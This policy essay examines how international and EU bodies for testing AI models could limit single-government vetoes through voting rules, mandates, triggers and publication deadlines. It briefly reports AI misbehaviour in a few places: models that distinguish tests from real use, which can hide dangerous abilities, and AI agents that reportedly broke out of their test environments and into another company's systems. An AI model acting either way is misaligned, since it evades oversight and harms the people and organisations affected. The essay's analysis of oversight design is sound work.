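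Russia argued that naming culprits went beyond the Chemical Weapons Convention and required an amendment, which a single vote against can defeat. The majority treated the new team as a way of carrying out the existing treaty, which needed only a two-thirds vote. Members of an AI body would probably have the same argument the first time a majority wanted to test for something the founding text did not mention.

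The new team published its first report in April 2020 and held the Syrian air force responsible for three attacks in March 2017. Syria had refused to deal with the team, which relied on interviews, samples, satellite images and other material it could get without Syrian help. The vote had removed Russia's formal veto, but Syria could still deny access to its territory, which made the investigation harder without stopping it. An AI tester who cannot get access to a closed model before release has fewer other sources of evidence.

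The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, lets a majority bind governments that voted no. The parties can use an *adjustment* to tighten the limits on a chemical the treaty already covers. If they cannot reach consensus, an adjustment needs two thirds of the parties present and voting, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the industrialised ones. It binds every party six months after formal notice, and no parliament has to ratify it.

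The second condition gives industrialised countries much more protection than their numbers alone would. About 50 of the 198 parties count as industrialised. If all 198 voted, 67 would have to vote against an adjustment to deny it a two-thirds majority. Under the second condition, about 25 industrialised countries could block it by themselves, though no single country could.

The parties to the Montreal Protocol have tightened its limits several times, each time by consensus rather than under the voting rule. The rule may still have helped, since a government that knows it can be outvoted has a reason to bargain, but this can't be proved from the record. Industry was also developing substitutes for the banned chemicals, which made agreement easier. The rule can bind a dissenting government only on how much of a listed chemical countries may produce and use. Adding a new chemical takes an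 amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

### Do powerful states need a veto to take part?

The main argument against majority voting is that powerful states will refuse to join a body that can outvote them, or will leave after losing a vote. This would hurt AI testing, because the state most likely to object, the United States, is also home to most of the companies whose models the testers want to examine. A body might therefore accomplish more with a veto, if that is what it takes to keep the United States as a member.

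Advocates of the IMF use this argument openly. The Bretton Woods Committee's *BWC Backgrounder* on the pending quota increase points out that the increase would leave the American veto intact. The Trump administration's choices also seem to fit. It withdrew from 66 international bodies but stayed in the IMF, and GZERO Media's *The IMF has survived Trump’s hostility toward global institutions* concludes that the administration opposes institutions it cannot influence or whose priorities conflict with its own. Forethought cites a study by Blake and Payton of about 300 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1944 and 2005, which found that those dealing with security were more likely to require unanimity. Governments that see advanced models as a security matter will presumably want the same protection.

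But one of the 66 bodies the Trump administration left was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), even though it works by consensus and American delegates could object to the wording of every summary for policymakers. The IMF offers Washington much more than a blocking vote. In 2025, at American urging, it agreed to lend $20 billion to Argentina, whose president is an ally of Trump. It is hard to say how much of the Fund's appeal to Washington comes from the veto and how much from its lending.

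Forethought's other example, the International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining, is also ambiguous. The note suggests that the authority lost the United States as a member because developing countries would not accept weighted voting. Yet a 1994 agreement rewrote the mining rules largely to meet American objections, and gave groups of states with particular interests the power to block decisions in the authority's council. The United States signed the agreement, but the Senate has never approved it, so the offer of a veto was not enough to secure American membership.

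Russia stayed in the OPCW after losing the 2018 vote. Leaving would have restricted its trade in certain chemicals, because the Chemical Weapons Convention limits that trade with countries outside it. The Montreal Protocol also restricts trade with non-members. Members of these treaties can outvote a powerful country without driving it out, partly because it would lose trade by leaving. An AI testing body has nothing comparable to withhold from the United States, which has its own testers and most of the leading companies. The argument for a veto is therefore stronger for AI than it was for chemical weapons, at least until the body provides something that the US government or American companies would not want to lose.

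Keeping a powerful member satisfied has drawbacks too. GZERO Media writes that the IMF scaled back its work on climate and gender under American pressure, and reportedly dropped a candidate for chief economist who had criticised Trump's tariffs. Several studies suggest that American allies get more favourable terms from international lenders than other countries do, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions*. A testing body under similar pressure might stay open and fully funded but avoid the models or dangers that its most important member did not want examined.

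### Does consent give findings more authority?

A second argument for the veto is that governments cannot easily dismiss a finding they have approved. In the IPCC, governments help choose the questions, review the drafts and approve the summaries, while scientists remain responsible for the evidence. Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that too much government involvement damages a panel's scientific credibility, while complete isolation can make its findings irrelevant to policymakers.

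But approval is slow, and Oweke adds that the IPCC's approval sessions have become harder as climate change has become more politicised. An IPCC assessment cycle takes six or seven years, and an evaluation of an AI model would be useless long before then. The UN's AI panel, by contrast, published its preliminary report less than five months after the appointments.

Governments considered both approaches when they negotiated the panel. The developing countries' bloc wanted governments to have a limited role in guiding it, and richer countries strongly opposed any such role. Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, suggested a compromise. A council of 40 states would approve the annual report, by a two-thirds vote if consensus failed. Any state could add a footnote of dissent, but changing the experts' text would also require a two-thirds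 vote. If all 40 voted, one government could record its disagreement, 14 could block the report's approval, and 27 could change its text.

The Assembly chose a more independent panel, whose findings do not need government approval. After one report and one brief, it is hard to judge whether this has weakened the panel's authority. The United States rejects global governance of AI in any case, and signing a diluted summary might not have changed its policy. Forethought mentions a survey in which people who work at international organisations rated bodies that decide by consensus as less effective at solving problems, although they saw careful deliberation as a source of legitimacy. The survey measured opinions, not results, but it suggests that being heard may give governments much of the benefit of consent, even without a veto.

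Unlike a scientific assessment, a test result can be reproduced by other testers with access to the same model, so its authority can rest on the method. Government consent matters more when a body also says that a score is alarming or that a company should delay a release.

### Reassuring a state that may lose the vote

One answer to governments' fear of being outvoted is to limit majority voting to operations. Members of a testing body would need unanimity to change its founding text or give it new powers, but a majority could choose test methods, appoint staff and publish results. Technical unions in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries are a good precedent. According to Forethought's history, they were among the first international bodies to vote by majority. Governments accepted this because the subjects were narrow, and because the technical experts who often represented them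 were more willing than diplomats to lose a vote.

Majority voting does not remove the veto over a testing body's operations if the annual budget still requires unanimity. ITER, an international project to develop fusion energy, uses weighted votes but requires unanimity for its budget and the choice of its director-general, so a single member can interrupt it at regular intervals. The OPCW's members, by contrast, can approve a budget by a two-thirds majority, and in November 2018 they did so to fund the new investigators over Russian opposition.

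A double majority requires a vote to meet two conditions. The EU uses one when its governments vote on measures under the AI Act, and the Montreal Protocol, which also uses one, has kept nearly every country as a party. Double majorities protect groups of states from being outvoted, but they make decisions harder because opponents can block a measure by defeating either condition. How easily they can do so depends on the thresholds. According to the IMF's *Acceptances of the Proposed Amendment of the Articles of Agreement* (2017), amending the Fund's charter requires the approval of three fifths of its members, holding 85% of the votes. In a Fund of 189 members, either 77 small countries together or the United States alone could block an amendment.

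In the imaginary ten-member body, a better voting rule would require approval from seven governments together holding at least 60 of the 100 weighted votes. The 40% contributor could not block a decision alone but would need only one ally to do so, while small members would need four governments. The large contributor would have a lot of influence, but the others could still outvote it. It is doubtful that Washington would accept even this, given that it objected to a UN panel with no power over anyone.

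The third possibility is an *opt-out*, which lets the majority go ahead while the objector stays outside a particular decision. Changes to the World Health Organization's health regulations, for example, bind every member that does not reject them in time. The United States rejected a set of amendments in July 2025, but they still took effect for most other countries that September. The United States had already decided to leave the organisation, and the opt-out did not change that.

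An opt-out can also fail because the approval threshold is too high. As part of its quota reform, the IMF wanted to shrink a set of emergency credit lines from 40 participants. Under a safeguard in the plan, if participants providing 90% of the total credit agreed, the change could go ahead for them while any participant that did not consent kept its credit line unchanged. By October 2025, 38 of the 40 had consented, but they provided only 83.9% of the credit. The United States was one of the two that had not consented, and its share was large enough to block the others from going ahead without it.

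In AI testing, opt-outs suit common methods and published findings. A government that disagrees with a method can decline to use it, and one that disputes a result can attach its own explanation. Opt-outs work much less well for access to models. If the United States opted its companies out of a testing programme, the other members could continue, but without most of the models they had set out to test.

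## What can governments agree in advance so that no later vote is needed?

When governments set up a shared body, they can settle questions that an objector could later use against it: how long it will exist, what will start a test, what it may spend while members argue over a new budget, and when it will publish. But a government may refuse to join if it has to give up every later chance to say no.

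### Why renewal dates matter

The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) has 57 member states, including Russia, Ukraine and the United States, and takes most decisions by consensus. In March 2014, days after Russia annexed Crimea, all 57 agreed to send unarmed civilian monitors to Ukraine. The first mandate lasted six months, according to Swissinfo's *Russia agrees to monitoring mission in Ukraine* (2014), and the governments later renewed it a year at a time. The monitors recorded ceasefire violations and arranged local truces so that crews could repair water, gas and power lines. They carried out nearly 18,000 patrols in 2021. In March 2022 the mission had 1,291 members, according to OSCE's *Chairman-in-Office and Secretary General expressed regret that no consensus reached* (2022).

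The mandate of the OSCE monitoring mission to Ukraine was due to expire on 31 March 2022, five weeks after Russia launched its full-scale invasion. Russia blocked an extension by refusing to join the consensus. Liechtenstein (2022), in *Russia blocks mandate extension of OSCE monitoring mission to Ukraine*, reports that the vast majority of members wanted an extension or some other OSCE presence in the country. Four weeks after the mandate expired, the OSCE (2022) announced that it would close the mission.

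The invasion had already stopped the patrols. The OSCE paused monitoring on 7 March, when it finished evacuating its international staff. Russia's refusal ended the hope of keeping vehicles, drones, cameras and local employees on standby in case of a ceasefire. If the mandate had been open-ended, Russia would have needed the other 56 governments to agree to close the mission, although its army could still have kept monitors out of the territory it held.

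The funding for the OSCE's monitoring mission in Ukraine expired on the same date as its mandate. UNIAN's *Mandate of OSCE SMM to Ukraine extended by one year* (2017) reports that a single decision extended the mandate and set a budget of €105.5 million, both until 31 March 2018. The OSCE's office in Armenia had a similar weakness. Its mandate expired at the end of 2016 because Azerbaijan would not support an extension, and after four more months of talks the OSCE began to close the office.

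If a body works by consensus and its mandate has to be renewed, one government can end it by refusing to renew. An open-ended mandate prevents this, because any one member could then block a decision to close the body. But founders may not be able to get an open-ended mandate. Russia agreed to six months of monitoring in 2014 and probably would not have agreed to a permanent mission. A possible compromise is automatic renewal, under which the mandate continues each year unless, say, two thirds of the members vote to end it.

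### Letting a minority start an investigation

The OSCE also has a procedure that one government cannot block, called the Moscow Mechanism. Its members adopted it by consensus in 1991 to investigate alleged breaches of their commitments on human rights and democracy. Benedek (2025) draws on experience as an author of three of the mechanism's reports to explain how it works in *The Moscow Mechanism of the OSCE*.

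Under the rules of the CSCE, now the OSCE, a state first asks another to invite a mission of experts. If the second state does not set one up within ten days, the first can send its own investigators with the support of five other states. In especially serious cases, ten states together can skip the request and choose an expert from a standing list. The state under investigation may choose a second expert, but if it does not do so within six days, the first expert works alone.

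In these contested cases, the experts have two weeks to write their report, and the state under investigation has two more to comment. The OSCE's Permanent Council then discusses the report but does not have to adopt it, and the OSCE normally publishes it straight afterwards. The states that asked for the investigation pay for it. An objecting state therefore cannot block the mission by withholding its vote or its money.

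Governments have used the OSCE's Moscow Mechanism at least nine times since the start of 2022, mostly over Russia's war in Ukraine. On 14 May 2026, 41 states, not including the United States, asked for an investigation into Russia's indoctrination of Ukrainian children, according to the UK government's *Joint Statement on the invocation of the OSCE Moscow Mechanism* (2026). The experts' report came before the Permanent Council eight weeks later, on 9 July, according to Norway's *Joint Statement on the Report by the Experts* (2026).

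In January 2026, 24 states used the ten-state rule against Georgia. Shalva Papuashvili, the speaker of Georgia's parliament, dismissed the move, saying "Whatever mechanism they want, let them activate it" (Caucasus Watch, *OSCE Activates the Moscow Mechanism*, 2026). The investigation went ahead, and its report called on Georgia to release political detainees and stop trying to ban opposition parties (InterPressNews, *24 OSCE participating states issue joint statement urging Georgian government*).

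The mechanism is much smaller than the monitoring mission. It has no permanent investigators, and Russia refuses to cooperate with it, so experts depend on witnesses, human-rights groups and satellite images. The first team to investigate the invasion did not have time to examine the killings at Bucha in depth, so the same states had to ask for a second report. The OSCE can rarely agree on what to do about the findings, because that requires consensus.

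Other organisations can still act on these reports. After a 2020 report on Belarus, 19 states backed a group of charities that collects evidence for possible prosecutions.

A testing body could let any three of its ten members start a test without a vote. It might have to limit how often they do so, since tests of advanced models use scarce staff and computing power. Charging the requesters would discourage frivolous tests but also give rich members more influence over what the body examines.

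### Letting an event start a test

A mandate can also name events that automatically trigger a test. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), 22 leaders, including those of Germany, Canada and Australia, urged UN members to explore an institution that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". The call is not binding and leaves the thresholds for later negotiation (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). The leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France had not signed it.

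A capability threshold is hard to use as a trigger. Suppose the mandate requires a full investigation of any model that can complete UK AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a computer network. Someone must first run the simulation on the model, so a government that controls access to the model can prevent the investigation by blocking the test. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that tests may also miss dangerous abilities because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

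Events that outsiders can see make better triggers. A test could start when a developer announces a model above a certain size, when a serious incident occurs, or when a model scores high on a public benchmark. Governments would also have to specify in the mandate who decides whether such an event has happened. If the members decide by consensus, an objector can block the test by denying that it has, so leaving the decision to the body's director is safer.

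### Reverse consensus at the World Trade Organization

Some decisions need the members' formal approval because they have legal effects. Under *reverse consensus*, such a decision takes effect unless every member agrees to stop it, so one member's support is enough for it to pass.

The World Trade Organization (WTO) uses reverse consensus to adopt rulings in trade disputes. Before 1995, under the GATT system, a panel of experts heard each complaint, but its report had legal force only if the member governments adopted it by consensus, so the losing government could block it. The European Community did this in 1993 and 1994, after two panels found against its rules on banana imports.

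WTO members must adopt a panel's report within 60 days unless one of the parties appeals or all the members present agree to reject it. They must adopt a ruling on appeal within 30 days unless all those present agree to reject it. Adoption is practically automatic because the winning government would have to agree to reject a ruling in its own favor. In September 1997 the members adopted a new ruling against the European banana rules. The Europeans could not block it, but they took until 2001 to settle with the United States and until 2009 to settle with Latin American exporters.

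Reverse consensus helps only with the decisions it covers. WTO members still choose appeal judges by ordinary consensus, so the United States was able to block appointments until the appeal court had too few judges.

Reverse consensus would also be dangerous for some decisions, because a single government in favor could commit all the others. The WTO limits this danger by having independent experts write the rulings under a fixed procedure. A testing body could use reverse consensus to release reports that outside scientists have reviewed, but it should not use the rule to increase its budget or take on new powers.

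The founders could set a publication date for ordinary test results in the mandate, so that no one has to decide whether to release them. CAISI had no such protection in June 2026, when White House officials reportedly told it to stop publishing. An exception for details that would help an attacker is reasonable, but a member that could decide which details qualify could withhold an embarrassing report. The mandate should leave that decision to an official of the body and require the body to publish the main finding in any case.

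### Keeping money and staff in place

A body with an open-ended mandate can still lose its authority to spend. A carry-over clause prevents this by extending the old budget until members approve a new one. For example, if the European Union starts a year without a budget, it can generally spend one twelfth of the previous year's amount each month. However, a government can still withhold its share, and inflation reduces what the old budget will buy as a dispute goes on.

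Staff need similar protection. Governments lent the OSCE its international monitors in Ukraine and could recall them. A testing body would be safer if it hired its own evaluators on contracts that do not end with the budget year.

Senior appointments can lapse just as mandates can. In July 2020 the OSCE lost its secretary general and three other senior officials at once, after a few governments, starting with Azerbaijan and Tajikistan, objected to renewing some of them. The posts stayed vacant until December. Judges at the International Court of Justice, by contrast, stay in office until someone fills their seats.

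This rule lets a government that likes the incumbent block every successor. To prevent that, a mandate can name someone to choose if the members fail to. The Moscow Mechanism has such a provision for its experts. Under the original CSCE rules, if the first two experts could not agree on a third within eight days, a senior official could choose one from the list.

### The International AI Safety Report

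The International AI Safety Report is the clearest example in AI of independence agreed in advance. The British government commissioned it at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, with the support of 28 countries and the EU. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it. According to *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), Britain set the procedures alone and gave the chair full editorial control.

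More than 30 countries and international organisations nominate members of an advisory panel, which gives only technical feedback on drafts. The writers decide which feedback to use. When the Irish member thought the tone of the 2024 interim report was too negative, the panel's rules allowed a short published dissent but no veto.

The United States supported the first full edition, in January 2025, but not the second. Bengio said American officials had commented on drafts and then declined to back the final version. The US Commerce Department gave no explanation. The second edition still came out on 3 February 2026, two weeks before the summit in India it was written for. Its list of nominating countries no longer included the United States.

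This was a fairly easy test of the report's independence, because the United States had withheld only its endorsement and the writers, like the UN panel's experts, don't need models to test. Bengio still regretted losing the endorsement, since he thinks wider agreement makes the findings more useful.

Governments have far more control over the IPCC's climate reports. Representatives of 195 governments approve each summary line by line, so a delegation can block a sentence it dislikes until the others agree to different wording. Pouget and colleagues noted that critics have accused the IPCC of making its predictions too optimistic for the sake of compromise, but still recommended a similar process for the UN's AI panel, alongside a faster annual report by independent scientists. The UN chose an independent panel instead, so neither of the two main international assessments of AI now gives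 governments a veto over the text.

The AI Safety Report still depends on British support. Its secretariat is in UK AISI, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), and its first mandate lasted only a year. The chair controls the text, but that would not keep the report going if the British government decided not to commission another edition.

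### A sample mandate for a joint testing body

For the imaginary body with ten member governments, a short mandate might read as follows:

1. The body tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks or helping people make biological weapons. It continues until eight members vote to close it.
2. The director starts a test within ten days if a developer announces a model that meets the published criteria, if a member reports a serious incident, or if three members ask for one. The director decides whether any of these things has happened.
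3. The last approved budget continues, with an adjustment for inflation, until the members approve another. Staff keep their contracts in the meantime.
4. The director stays in office until a successor arrives. If the members have not chosen one within a year of the end of the term, the scientific board picks someone from a list that the members drew up beforehand.
5. The members and the developer have two weeks to comment on a draft report. The body publishes the report and their comments 60 days after the test starts. Its security officer may remove details that would help an attacker, but must leave in the main finding. Only all ten members together can stop publication.
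6. The members review the mandate every two years. Seven of them can change the criteria, methods and deadlines, while any other change needs all ten. The existing text applies until they agree on a new one.

Suppose a developer announces a new model on 1 March, and its home government objects that a foreign test would endanger national security. The model meets the criteria, so the director starts the test on 11 March without asking the members. The objecting government receives the draft report in late April and sends a critical comment. It also asks the other members to stop publication, but one refuses, and the report comes out on 10 May with the comment attached.

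If the government then votes against the next budget, the old one continues, and if it blocks a new director, the current one stays. It could still try to close the body, but it would need seven other governments to join it.

The six clauses remove the objecting government's formal vetoes, but it could still obstruct testing in practice. If it persuaded the developer to withhold the model, the mandate would not help. The testers would have to wait for the public version, and could test it only if the developer let them buy access. The government could also stop paying its contribution.

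### What if the mandate goes out of date?

AI changes faster than governments usually amend their agreements, so testers with a detailed mandate could soon be looking for the wrong things. Bengio and colleagues report that the coding tasks AI agents could reliably complete grew in a year from those that take a person under ten minutes to those that take about half an hour. They found that even annual publication of their report was too slow and began issuing updates in between, according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026). They also narrowed the second edition, leaving out subjects such as copyright and privacy, partly to complement the UN panel. This might have been difficult if governments had fixed the report's contents in 2023.

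Governments last amended the Moscow Mechanism's rules in 1993, and 41 states still found it useful in 2026, though Russia and Belarus call it obsolete. One reason it has lasted is that the rules fix the procedure but let the states that request an investigation choose its subject. A testing body could copy this by putting its deadlines and publication rights in the mandate and its list of tests in a separate document that is easier to change.

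Governments can also agree to schedule reviews instead of renewals. Failure to agree at a renewal ends the work, whereas after a failed review it continues under the old rules. The sample mandate therefore requires members to review the text every two years but sets no date on which an objector could end the work.

A review can still fail to fix anything. Benedek would like the Moscow Mechanism to have narrower assignments, better support for its experts and more regular follow-up on their recommendations. Changing its formal rules would presumably require consensus, so the governments that refuse to cooperate with it could block such changes. To avoid this, the sample mandate lets seven members update the criteria and methods.

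Governments that expect to be in the minority may find this hard to accept, because the other members could later make a modest testing programme much more intrusive. The founders could reassure them by listing the dangers that the body may test for and requiring unanimity to add another. But a list drawn up in 2023 might well have left out groups of AI agents breaking into another company's systems, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, and a single government could then have blocked its addition.

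## Can a supranational body appoint the testers and order the tests?

The European Commission, the EU's executive, can already appoint testers and order tests. It is a *supranational body*, which means it can make decisions that bind its member states, or companies that do business there, without getting each government's consent for each decision. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to order developers to open their models for testing, and no single member state can stop it. As of early December, it does not seem to have issued such an order.

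The AI Office is a department of the Commission, not a separate agency. It answers to 27 commissioners, one from each member state, who decide by simple majority. The EU treaties forbid the commissioners to take instructions from their governments.

### From an alert to a fine

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, covers general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Developers have extra duties if their models pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm such as cyberattacks or a loss of human control. A model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or learning that it will.

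| Step in the AI Act | Who decides | What one member state can do |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision (Article 88) | The Commission, through the AI Office | Its regulators can ask the Commission to act |
| Alert about a model (Article 90) | A majority of the scientific panel | Nothing |
| Request for information (Article 91) | The Commission | Nothing |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | The AI Office | Give advice beforehand |
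| Corrective measures (Article 93) | The Commission | Nothing |
| Fine (Article 101) | The Commission, subject to review in court | Nothing |

A government that dislikes a decision can ask the EU's Court of Justice to annul it, but the decision stays in force in the meantime unless the court suspends it.

The Commission has exclusive power to supervise these developers under Article 88 of the EU AI Act (activeMind.legal, *Article 88*), so national regulators cannot do it. Under the EU's privacy law, by contrast, the regulator in the country where a company has its European headquarters leads the case against it. Christoph (2026) argues in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that central enforcement avoids the delays and inconsistencies of 27 national privacy authorities. Central enforcement also prevents a government from protecting a local company by telling its regulator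 to go slowly.

A panel of independent scientists from outside the Commission can take the first step. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel can send the AI Office a formal alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk in the EU. The AI Office must tell the AI Board, on which each member state has one representative, before acting on the alert, but it does not need the Board's permission.

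The Commission can then ask the developer for documents and any other information it needs to judge whether the company is obeying the law. The European Commission's *Article 91* also lets the scientific panel ask the Commission to request information on the panel's behalf.

The AI Office can evaluate the model itself if the answers are not good enough or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It has to consult the Board first, but the European Commission's *Article 92* does not require the Board to agree. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint outside experts to run the tests.

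According to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), this access may include the model's weights, the computers that host it and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would show what the testers were doing.

After an evaluation, the Commission can tell the developer to reduce a serious systemic risk. Under Article 93, it can also tell a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Christoph points out that a company may instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding. In an urgent case, the Commission can temporarily keep a model off the EU market without waiting for a full investigation, if the developer appears to have broken the law and there is a risk of serious damage.

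The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage is the higher figure for companies with turnover above €500 million, so a developer with sales of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The same 3% applies to companies that refuse information or access, although Christoph gives a maximum of 1% for them. The developer has at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, and the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

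### How the Commission chooses the experts

The European Commission chose the members of the AI Act's scientific panel from people who applied directly, whereas in many international bodies governments nominate the experts or vote on them. Applications were open from 16 June to 14 September 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission opened consultation on selection of experts for Scientific Panel*. The Commission had to consult the member states on how many experts to appoint, but not on which people to choose.

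The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) still gives each country some reassurance. The panel can have up to 60 members. It should include one to three nationals of each EU country and of Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, provided that suitable people apply. At least four fifths must come from those countries. Members serve for two years, which the Commission can renew, and they may not work for an AI developer or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. The Commission can replace members who have to leave early from a reserve list, so governments do not have to argue again over each vacancy.

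Eleven of the 60 experts on the European Commission's list come from outside this group of countries. They include the Americans Miles Brundage and Michael Chen, the Chinese researcher Zhijing Jin, and Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report. Their governments did not send them and cannot recall them. The members nominated the Irish researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair.

The panel needs a majority of its members to issue an alert, which is 31 if all 60 seats are filled. It needs a third, or 20, to ask the AI Office to request information on its behalf. In both cases, the AI Office has two weeks to decide what to do, and it can refuse. The panel can therefore issue an alert over any government's objection, but it cannot make the Commission act.

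For an evaluation, the Commission can appoint members of this panel directly or choose other experts through an open call. It may keep a standing list to avoid repeating the search each time. It must examine an expert's financial and management ties to developers, including any contracts over at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object in writing that an expert is not independent, but the Commission decides.

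*Article 84* of the Act also requires the European Commission to designate at least one permanent "Union AI testing support structure", which means formally appointing a laboratory or expert to carry out official tests. These structures have the same tasks as the testing facilities under the EU's product-safety law, which test products for regulators and develop new methods. Under that law, the Commission can designate a public laboratory in a member state or one of its own. If a government declined to offer its laboratory, the Commission could use another. It is unclear whether the Commission has designated an AI structure yet, and Article 84 sets no deadline.

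### When the member states do vote

The Commission needed detailed rules on access, experts and fines before it could use its powers properly. It writes such rules itself, as *implementing acts*, but must first put them to a committee of officials from the member states. The committee votes by the same qualified majority as the Council of ministers, which requires at least 55% of member states (15 of 27), representing at least 65% of the population.

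Opponents can deny the draft a majority in two ways. Any 13 states can do it, whatever their size, because that leaves only 14. A smaller group can do it if it has at least four members and represents more than 35% of the EU's population. Germany, France and Italy together have about 47% of the population but still need a fourth country.

In November 2023, during the negotiations on the AI Act, those three governments jointly opposed binding rules for the models the AI Office now supervises, and proposed codes of conduct instead. They won some concessions, but the rules stayed binding, and all 27 governments approved the compromise in February 2024.

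A blocking minority in the committee may not be enough to stop a draft. If there is no qualified majority for or against it, the committee has given no opinion, and the Commission can usually adopt the draft anyway. But if 14 states oppose the draft, or if it concerns human health or safety, the Commission has to revise it or take it to an appeal committee made up of the same states. Only a qualified majority against the draft can stop it there.

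This happened with the weedkiller glyphosate in 2023. Governments twice failed to reach a qualified majority for or against renewing its approval, and the Commission then renewed it for ten years. The procedure shifts the burden of building a majority from the Commission to its opponents. To be sure of blocking a decision, an objecting government has to persuade at least 14 others, and together they must represent at least 65% of the EU's population.

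The committee gave a favourable opinion on the rules for evaluating AI models, and the Commission adopted them on 20 July 2026. They took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The Commission can now order tests without going back to the committee each time.

The powers have no expiry date. To remove them, the Commission would have to propose a change to the AI Act, and the European Parliament and a qualified majority of governments would have to accept it. The most recent amendment shows that the Act can be changed. Ministers voted on it on 29 June 2026, according to the Council of the European Union's *Voting result* (2026). It postponed the Act's main duties for high-risk AI systems but left the AI Office's new powers unchanged, as the law firm WSGR notes.

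One government has more leverage over funding, because EU governments must agree unanimously on the seven-year budget that limits what the Commission can spend. If they fail to agree, the limits from the final year of the old budget continue. One government therefore could not close the AI Office by blocking the budget, but it could make it harder for the office to hire the people it needs.

### The AI Office's record since August 2026

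Before August the AI Office had to ask for access, much as UK AISI does. By May, OpenAI had offered the Commission its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, but four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos had led to nothing definite, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after the powers took effect. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were titled "Simple request for information" but were harder to answer than that suggests. Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions.

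Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* divides the Commission's information requests into two sets. One covered safety, security, independent testing and how companies monitor their models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. The Commission has not named the companies, but *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that they are in the United States, Europe and Asia.

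In September, after OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments, a Commission spokesman said it was "high time" for developers to get their models under control. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that he also raised the possibility of recalling a model. The scientific panel held a special meeting on loss of control on 9 October. Two days later the Commission was still reviewing the companies' replies, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

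The Commission has not publicly reported any evaluation under Article 92, any corrective measure or any fine. Four months is a short time for a regulator, and the law encourages it to ask questions first. The Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls technical talks with developers its "first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases where talks fail.

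But it may not have been ready to test much. In September it was still building its own secure environments for testing advanced models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reports that the unit responsible for evaluating the most advanced models had 36 people in July. In May, five members of the European Parliament from different political groups had warned that the AI Office's resources did not match its tasks. Christoph cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain to raise the staff supervising general-purpose models to at least 160 by 2030.

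The Commission can hire help. It has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist who also sits on the panel, as the AI Office's lead scientific adviser, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). It has also invited bids for technical assistance, including the testing of AI agents. Contractors would add skilled people quickly, but many of the best evaluators have worked for the developers and might not qualify as independent.

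Giving one institution all these decisions has a further weakness. The Commission can leave a power unused, and no member state or group of scientists can make it act. It also negotiates trade agreements for the whole EU, so a foreign government can press it over AI by making threats on other issues. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. A test that no member state can veto may still not happen if the Commission decides that it would do too much harm to the EU's other interests.

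### How the OPCW spreads its tests over many laboratories

The OPCW has its own laboratory but relies on laboratories in its member states to analyse samples from suspected attacks. Many of these belong to governments, including rivals such as the United States, Russia and China. The OPCW therefore guards against the risk that any of these laboratories might refuse to help, or might do the work badly or dishonestly.

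To qualify, a laboratory needs an accredited quality system and must keep taking part in the OPCW's proficiency tests. The organisers send each laboratory samples to which they may have added traces of chemical weapons or related substances. The laboratory has 15 days to report what the samples contain and supply the evidence. Graders give an A for a complete answer and lower marks for missing a substance, and they fail any laboratory that reports a substance that is not there.

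To qualify, a laboratory needs at least two As and a B in its last three tests. The member states agreed on the criteria, and the OPCW's director-general applies them. A laboratory whose marks drop too far is suspended from analysing real samples until it improves. Governments don't have to vote on the suspension, and the laboratory's own government cannot prevent it.

When OPCW inspectors bring back a sample for off-site analysis, the director-general chooses at least two designated laboratories to receive portions of it. The OPCW also sends control samples, some clean and some containing a known chemical, without telling the laboratories which are which. If a laboratory finds a nerve agent in a clean sample, the OPCW knows that something has gone wrong.

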